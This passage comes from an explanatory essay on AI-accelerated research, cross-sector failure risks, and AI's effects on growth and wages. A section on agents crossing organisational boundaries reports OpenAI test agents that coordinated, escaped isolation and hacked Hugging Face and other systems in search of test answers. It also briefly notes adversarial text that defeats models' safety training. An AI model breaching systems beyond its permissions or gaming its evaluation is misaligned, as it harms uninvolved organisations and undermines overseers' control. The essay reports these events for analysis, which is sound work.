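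When $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how far research effort can grow. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and equal weights, a laboratory that starts with balanced amounts of chips and researchers could not more than double its effective research effort, however many AI researchers it added.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, so how the companies changed their mix of chips and staff shows how readily one replaces the other. The estimate was 2.58, well inside the range where acceleration is possible. But as models grow, a realistic experiment needs more compute. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford, rather than its raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes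 no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

So the same 27 data points support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They warn that this could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong, since the assumption determines how many experiments a company can run. AI companies could learn more by giving teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

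Training needs compute as well. Many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising $A$ further does nothing until the company gets more compute. Researchers may have found such algorithms only because compute was growing, and they might look for other kinds if it stopped.

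Davidson and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the stock of chips is fixed. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which in turn improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory and find that progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die down on its own, but progress would accelerate if the loops that run through revenue added more than 0.4. The revenue loops take longer to work, since somebody has to build the chips and the power supply. Local opposition can also slow them. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

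People are a bottleneck, too, as long as some research tasks need them. If a tenth of the work needs people and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. More efficient AI does more of the work it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share that only people can do. In this example, efficiency can't raise the tenfold limit, but cutting the human share to a hundredth would raise it to a hundredfold.

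### What AI contributes to research now

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures:

| Who measured it | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from a staff survey | How much Claude raises their productivity, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| METR, from a survey of technical workers | How much AI raises their productivity, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
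| Anthropic, from its own records | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic, comparing Claude with human researchers | How often Claude made the better research decision | 50% for its 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI, from its own records | Share of research compute spent on running AI for coding | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 |

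The figures get smaller the more directly they measure progress in AI. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code but felt only four times as productive, and METR's November study, described earlier, found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. The three figures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but much of the extra code plausibly adds little to research. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is also less dramatic than it sounds. The share of the company's research compute used to run AI for coding must have started at 1% or less, since a share cannot exceed 100%.

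AI's results on tests of research ability are mixed. According to the companies' own reports, their models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but still fail most complex debugging problems. Si and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with ideas from human researchers, though a good proposal is only the first step in a research project. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied four attempts by AI to do research autonomously and found weaknesses in choosing what to do and in carrying it out, which is consistent with the high failure rate OpenAI recorded for its own agents.

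*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that AI's growing role in research does not by itself show that a self-sustaining loop exists. An assistant that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles the pace of research only once. A loop requires the resulting better models to raise productivity again, by enough to make up for the harder problems that remain.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

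Cunningham and colleagues, who include researchers at METR and several universities, try to measure this. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points with each doubling of effective compute. At the boundary where $k/b = 1$, the loop sustains itself only if doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort. A 4.5-point gain would therefore have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

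The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. That gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6, below the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

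Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers speed up only the part of research that depends on labour. But 9% is an average, and the most recent figure could be higher. If the second of the two doublings in productivity had come in the last four points, for example, each of those points would have brought a gain of 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

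Their paper came out in September, two months before METR reported the faster progress at Anthropic. METR's finding makes a stronger loop more likely, but it can't show that the loop sustains itself. That would require progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, and every frontier company is still adding both.

An acceleration might also be brief. AI helps most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster, and some of these gains have a low limit. Code that already uses half a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls only by about half. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other step.

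The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and such AI need not be good at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues think a rapid acceleration is more likely to come first in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check. It might then spread, for instance if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn from a few examples on the job, as people do. Without such a discovery, AI could be superhuman at AI research and still fall short of superintelligence.

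Better data would make the uncertainty much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, and almost no direct measurements of how much research effort rises when a company adopts a better model. Sarma and colleagues think that AI speeding up AI research is the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability, and that only the companies can track it well. The companies have reasons to keep their results private, because publishing them could help competitors or attract regulation.

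## Why would the effects not stay within one sector?

Older kinds of automation have caused serious accidents, but the damage has usually stayed close to the system that failed. A crash in share prices in 2010 and a robotaxi accident in 2023 are both well documented, and it is easy to identify what limited the damage in each. Several of those limits would not apply to AI that does most intellectual work.

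### The share-price crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program's target doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, even if the extra trades were the same contracts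 being resold. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many.

In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover shortly after trading resumed.

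By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused when prices moved too far, and some of those firms then left the market. With hardly any buyers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. According to the staff report, most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, stressed that no single culprit caused the crash. Traders were already nervous, and those who profit from price differences between markets carried the disruption from one market to the next.

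The existing rules halted the whole stock market only after the Dow Jones index fell 10%, and that day it fell about 9%. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules that regulators approved two years later. Trades in most large companies' shares must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds. The whole market now stops when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. These market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, 2021).

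### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but still struck the pedestrian. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the taxi then stopped, but its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is the safest response to some collisions, so the taxi tried to pull over with the pedestrian still on the ground in front of it, and dragged the person about 20 feet.

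California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. In November it recalled the collision software in all 950 of its vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi still.

Cruise had left the dragging out of two of its crash reports. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, found out when it asked for the video, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision.

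### What kept the damage small

The purpose of each of these systems was well understood, so investigators could identify each fault and engineers or regulators could write a specific remedy. A program for selling futures should not ignore a collapsing price, and a car should not start moving with someone under it. The damage was also naturally limited. A taxi can injure only people near it, and an exchange can cancel trades, an option few other industries have.

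It was reasonably clear who had authority over each system, even without a single regulator. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney complained that two state agencies had overlapping powers over robotaxis, but either agency could find the company responsible. The systems could also be shut off within a known time. This took seconds at the exchange and a little over three weeks at Cruise, where most of that time was spent finding out what had happened.

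The boundaries were not perfect even then. The 2010 crash spread from futures to shares, and all 950 Cruise vehicles had the same fault. Similar problems become more serious when the shared system is used well beyond one market or one company's cars.

### One fault in many industries

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. The update referred to 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This crashed the Windows computers that installed the update, about 8.5 million by Microsoft's estimate.

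The faulty CrowdStrike update affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, because such organisations are the most likely to pay for strong security. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some customers needed days to recover because staff had to repair machines by hand. An inspector who visited any one of these organisations beforehand would have found a reputable security product, correctly installed. The danger came from so many organisations using the same product.

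A frontier model could become a shared component for much more varied work. Suppose a pharmacy chain, a law firm and an electricity company all use one model, and an update makes it slightly worse at handling exceptions to a rule. The pharmacy misses a warning about a drug interaction, the law firm misreads a contract, and the electricity company schedules maintenance at the wrong time. Nobody would have reason to connect the three mistakes. CrowdStrike's fault was obvious because the computers stopped working, but a model with worse judgement would still produce fluent answers.

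Sharing a model need not increase the average number of errors, but it makes them coincide. Suppose three firms check the same document for fraud and each misses one fraud in ten. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given fraud with probability

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

If instead a shared weakness makes all three firms miss the same 5% of frauds, and each firm's own mistakes bring its total back up to 10%, about 5% of frauds get past all three. That is 50 times as many as before, even though each firm's own miss rate is unchanged.

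Buying language models from different suppliers seems to protect against shared errors less well than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would give 33%, because each question had three wrong options out of four. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar errors, but the more accurate models also made similar errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

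Some of this agreement is harmless. If an answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer, and people also fall for the same tempting wrong answers. Results on a multiple-choice test may not carry over to use in a hospital. Still, the trend is bad for anyone who hopes to use one company's model to check another's.

Shared weaknesses also help attackers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that text designed to defeat the safety training of freely available models often worked on commercial models too.

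However, one repair can also fix every copy, as Cruise's update did, while human drivers have to learn from their own accidents. Developers can also release an update to a few customers first, which catches faults that show up quickly. This helps less with faults that appear only in rare cases. Cruise needed three weeks of searching through old driving data and simulations to understand one such fault.

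### Thinking as a common input

AI that does most intellectual tasks could take over some of the work wherever people plan, calculate, write or diagnose problems, whereas a program that reads X-rays mainly changes radiology. Farms and building sites involve a good deal of this work, such as ordering materials and working out why a pump has stopped.

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995). These are technologies that most industries can use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. Those inventions create demand for better versions of the technology. For instance, cheap computer chips made the personal computer possible, and sales of personal computers helped pay for better chips. An improvement in the technology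 therefore matters to many industries at once, even if each needs its own inventions to benefit from it.

Improvements in narrow AI mostly don't carry over to other tasks. A better chess program doesn't help anybody with a tax return, and a company that wants narrow AI for a new task has to collect data and build a new system. With a general model, much of that work is already done. The company still has to connect the model to its records and check the results, but the model can already read the records.

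Falling prices would spread this further. Genewein and colleagues use the term "cognitive industrialization" for a future in which intellectual work becomes a standard product from interchangeable suppliers. They assume that the cost of computation for a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, from better chips and algorithms alone. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^6} \approx \$244{,}000$$

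in six years, and a little under $1,000 in ten. The prices that customers pay for a given test score have recently fallen even faster, by between 5 and 13 times a year depending on the study, though some of that comes from competition between suppliers.

This argument doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable, so it is more robust than most forecasts in this field, but it is still an extrapolation over ten years. Genewein and colleagues also note that much useful work may need larger and more expensive models. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders may each have to keep buying the best model available because the other side does.

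### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

A trading program sends orders to an exchange, which can refuse them, but an agent with internet access can interact with any organisation that has a computer online. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to their task.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws. It ran the tests on isolated computers, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages, reached the internet and searched other people's computers for answers to the test. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the field.

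| Date in 2026 | Whom it affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | OpenAI | During training, an agent left a first message for others on an internal service |
| 4 July | OpenAI | Heavy use by agents put that service out of action |
| 9 July | A customer of Modal, a cloud company | An agent took control of part of the customer's application |
| 10–12 July | Hugging Face | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and passwords |
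| 13–19 July | OpenAI | Agents gained administrator access to a group of research computers |

An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into public view. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Most of the agents already had the right answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had found them as well. It didn't, so the break-in earned them no extra points.

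People at OpenAI had noticed some of this in late May. But those who dealt with the failure of 4 July did not understand the messages, so they rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's security team received the decisive alert on 19 July, ten days after the agents entered the Modal customer's application. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and during that time did not know whom to ask to switch them off.

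The incident is limited evidence for effects across sectors. All the victims were technology companies, OpenAI's customers lost no data, and the agents were taking a hacking test. Agents doing routine office work, such as booking meeting rooms, are less likely to break into another company's servers. Much of the public account also comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early warnings and the final week.

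The agents stayed within one industry because the answers they were looking for seemed likely to be there. If the answers had seemed likely to be at a bank or a university, nothing about the system itself would have kept the agents out, and the only barrier would have been the target's own security. Hugging Face had not adopted the model, tested it or agreed to any risk, so a company that refuses to use agents can still have to defend itself against someone else's.

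### Research that changes other fields

AI would also affect sectors that barely use it, through the discoveries it helps researchers make. Genewein and colleagues collect examples from several fields. AI systems have already improved the design of computer chips, proposed new uses for existing drugs, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. These flaws matter to almost every industry because attackers can use each one to break into a computer until its owner installs the repair.

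How quickly a discovery changes a sector depends on what has to happen after it. Suppose a new drug reaches patients after three years of laboratory work and nine years of trials. AI that did the laboratory work instantly would shorten the wait by only a quarter. By contrast, a new method of attacking software can be used the day someone finds it, so the same research ability may transform computer security years before it has much effect on medicine.

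Faster research could also strain the safeguards at the end of the process. If laboratories proposed ten times as many drugs, even drug regulators that never used AI would have to assess more applications, find a quick way to reject most of them, or let the queue grow.

### Dependence between sectors

A hospital needs electricity, telephones, deliveries and a way to pay its staff. If each of these works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all four work together about 96% of the time. So a hospital that uses no AI itself can still lose a service because one of its suppliers relied on AI.

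Economies normally get some protection from size, because bad luck in one industry coincides with good luck in another. Take $n$ sectors of equal size, each with output that varies by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them. Total output then varies by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If an economy has 100 independent sectors that each vary by 10%, the whole economy varies by only 1%. If the sectors have a correlation of 0.25, it varies by about 5%, and adding more sectors barely reduces that. A widely used AI model that occasionally fails would raise the correlation. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) makes the related point that shocks to a supplier on which many industries depend do not average out, however finely one divides the economy.

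Dependence between sectors can also slow change. A factory that designs products in a day still waits months for a building permit or a delivery of steel. In normal times, such delays probably outweigh the disruption that the fastest sectors cause in the slowest.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this way of talking about AI gets the order of events wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they don't deny that AI will change most industries. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which brought great changes but gave people time to adjust.

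Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the gap between what AI can do and how it is deployed. Each sector has to adapt its own products and working habits to a new model, and the sectors where mistakes are most dangerous are the slowest, for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program by the company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a hospital. Part of the problem was that it used information about whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes "predicted" cases that doctors had already noticed.

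Experience like this makes hospitals cautious, and they must also meet legal requirements. Regulators already oversee medical software, cars and banks, and their rules still apply when a product contains a language model. Much of the knowledge a job requires is also unwritten, so developers can learn how well AI does the job only by trying it in the workplace, no faster than the workplace can tolerate. Self-driving cars could handle many roads long before they could carry passengers without a driver.

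Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophic mistakes. They argue that no sensible organisation would give AI control over important tasks before it had proved reliable on less important ones. Even then, the organisation could limit the system's permissions, monitor it and keep a way to stop it. Companies that neglect these precautions lose customers and permits. Cruise is a good example, since General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

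On this view, a general model reaches users as a collection of fairly narrow products. A hospital's version can summarise notes but not prescribe drugs, whatever else the underlying model can do. People would then have restored the limits that contained the Cruise accident.

### History and adoption

The history of general-purpose technologies mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity took decades to raise factory productivity. Owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts to drive the machines. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the building around the flow of work. Those gains required new buildings and new habits, so a better motor alone could not have produced them.

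By one measure, generative AI has spread much faster than personal computers did, but its use still varies widely between industries. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of working-age American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years from their first mass-market product to reach 20%. But people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A Census Bureau study, *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), found that about 18% of firms in the information sector used AI in early 2024, compared with 1.4% in construction. These figures come from before agents could do much, so the levels are certainly out of date, but the differences between industries are harder to dismiss.

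I would therefore expect the benefits of AI, and most of its effects on [productivity and jobs](#), to arrive sector by sector.

AI can harm an organisation no matter how quickly or slowly that organisation adopts it. Hugging Face's pace of adoption gave it no protection against OpenAI's agents, and a hospital's careful trials of a new tool don't cover the software its electricity supplier uses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, since they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who has the AI.

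Slow adoption limits common-mode failures, because a service that doesn't depend on a model won't fail when the model does. This protection is weaker when AI arrives inside products that an organisation already has. A hospital that spends two years assessing a diagnostic tool may receive a language model overnight in an update to its email program. Staff also use AI on their own phones, often without telling anyone.

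Sector-by-sector safeguards have another gap, which the CrowdStrike outage exposed in 2024. Each regulator can check that a bank or an airline has tested its systems, but none is responsible for noticing that all the banks and airlines depend on the same supplier. Finance has gone furthest towards closing this gap. Since January 2025, European Union rules have let financial supervisors directly oversee technology companies that many banks rely on, but only to protect the financial sector.

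## What would happen to work, incomes and growth?

Economists usually study automation by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some of the tasks and people keep the others, so the effect on a worker depends on which tasks remain. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them, and they are better paid. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because radiologists do more than read scans. AI that takes over three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise the worker's pay, because she can spend her whole day on the remaining quarter, which is now the scarce part. Driving for Uber consists mostly of one task, so Jones expects self-driving cars to lower drivers' pay.

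By the same reasoning, how much richer AI makes a whole economy depends less on how well machines do their tasks than on how many tasks still need people.

### Why the last tasks matter

Suppose an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. Machines then start doing a share $s$ of the work, measured by cost, for free. If everyone who used to do that work moves to the remaining tasks, output rises to at most

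$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times its old level. It doubles if half the work becomes free, because people can put twice as much time into the other half. It rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. As with AI research, only automating more tasks can raise these limits, and going from 90% to 99% adds far more than all the automation before it.

The calculation assumes that displaced workers find work in the remaining tasks. If none did, output wouldn't rise at all, just as free wheels don't help a carmaker that is short of engines.

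Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that more of one task can partly make up for less of another, to a degree set by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If the output of the remaining tasks doesn't change, total output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and with their preferred value of 0.3 for $\sigma$, making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by about 19%. These figures are low partly because displaced workers are assumed to produce nothing. If those workers and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks, the exponent would become $1/(1-\sigma)$, and free cognitive work would raise GDP by about 78%. The true figure is probably in between, since an accountant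 could become an electrician but would need time to retrain.

Both formulas grow without limit as $s$ approaches 1. Once no bottleneck task needs people, output depends on the number of machines, and machines can build more machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate this case. In their example, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and a tenth of it wears out. The economy then grows each year by

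$$\frac{0.5 - 0.1 - 0.04}{2} = 0.18$$

The 0.04 represents people's preference for consuming now rather than later, and the division by 2 reflects their dislike of sharp changes in consumption. Both reduce how much people reinvest. At 18% annual growth, output doubles about every four years, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

### Estimates of growth

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests that the economy may have needed these inventions just to sustain that rate. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has risen far less. Jones points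 out that people still have to decide what to calculate.

Economists' estimates of AI's effect vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lower estimates, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with a higher one the same year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) examines the case for very fast growth.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Effect on growth |
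|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI profitably takes over about 5% of tasks within ten years | Adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same approach, different readings of the data | Adds 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as fast as they have across private business | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry | About 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040 |
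| Korinek and Suh | Machines can do every task within 20 years | 18% a year in the end |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace human labour in most work | Could reach about ten times today's rate |

Acemoglu's estimate comes from a short multiplication. He took about a fifth of work, by value, to be exposed to AI, and assumed that automating 23% of that would pay off within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all work. With an average cost saving of about 14%, productivity would rise by

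$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

or two-thirds of a percent over the whole decade. The cost savings came from experiments with early language models, so the estimate says little about AI that can do a week of programming. But even if automating all the exposed work paid off, the same saving would add only about 0.3 points a year. A much larger effect requires AI to do more kinds of work, save far more on each task, or speed up invention.

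Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Their data are weak because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

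In the slow case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. In the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with the software loop, some limit would have to take effect before that happened.

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones scenario it discusses, mainly because it forecasts earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI company leaders to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

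Erdil and Besiroglu argued mainly from returns to scale. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output. It also doubles the effort that goes into new ideas, which make everyone more productive, so output eventually more than doubles. Today an economy can't turn extra output directly into extra workers, but it could use that output to build more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might prevent it.

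Land and minerals are examples of such bottlenecks. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model, growth eventually stops, even if machines can do every task. Human checking of AI work could be another bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is how much AI work people can verify, and that companies that skip this step will produce goods and services that only look valuable. This limit matters most where mistakes take years to surface, and least in fields like mathematics, where software can check the work.

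I find the bottleneck argument convincing for the next several years, because many essential tasks still need human workers. It can't settle what happens after that, because it depends on those tasks continuing to need human workers, and people disagree about how long they will.

### The falling cost of automated thinking

Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years, assuming that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost to a quarter every year. The estimate depends heavily on that rate. If the cost only halved each year, the same work would still cost nearly $1 million after ten years.

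Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that hardware will keep up. The performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. If hardware stopped improving and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the $1 billion task would still fall in cost to about $17,000 after ten years, so most of the forecast depends on algorithms.

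Cheaper computation also doesn't guarantee cheaper services. Genewein and colleagues note that developers may use much of it for AI research and simulations instead of serving customers. They also expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would limit the benefit of cheaper AI. If a firm spends $50 of every $100 on work that AI could do at the same price, a fourfold fall in AI's price reduces the firm's total cost to $62.50. A second fourfold fall reduces it to about $53, and a third to about $51. Making AI free after that would save the firm less than another dollar.

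Falling prices matter much more where AI is still too expensive to compete with people. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which found that, for many tasks, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But much of the cost in that study came from building a separate system for each job, and a general model avoids some of that cost.

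### Wages as a race

Automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises demand for work that machines can't do. It also pushes them down, because displaced workers compete for that work. Investment in new machines then makes labour scarce again, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

Their model gives a precise condition for when workers lose. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour. Labour is scarce as long as

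$$\frac{K}{\Phi} > \frac{L}{1-\Phi}$$

so that each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. The simulations start with $\Phi$ at 61% and 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If nobody invested in more machines, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 82% of the tasks. The other 18% would still need people, but too few to employ everyone. The rest would have to compete with machines on tasks both can do, and the wage would fall to a little over a third of its starting level.

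| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, then few | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

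These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The main model has only one kind of worker, who can switch tasks instantly, so it leaves out the years a displaced translator might spend retraining. The burst scenario shows that a collapse in wages wouldn't prove that AGI had arrived. Scarce resources worsen even the gentlest scenario, business as usual, in which wages peak after about ten years if minerals earn 10% of income.

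Korinek and Suh also consider remedies. Slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but it would reduce output by a growing amount. A society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. If it reserved enough of them, wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything.

### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies what happens in the long run if AGI can do all work and compute keeps growing. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. Output then becomes

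$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

if all work is a bottleneck. $Q$ is the amount of compute, $H$ is the compute needed to replicate everything workers do, and $A$ is how much output a unit of compute produces. People's contribution is now added to that of machines instead of multiplying it. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by $AH$, a smaller and smaller part of the total as $Q$ grows. This is what the title means.

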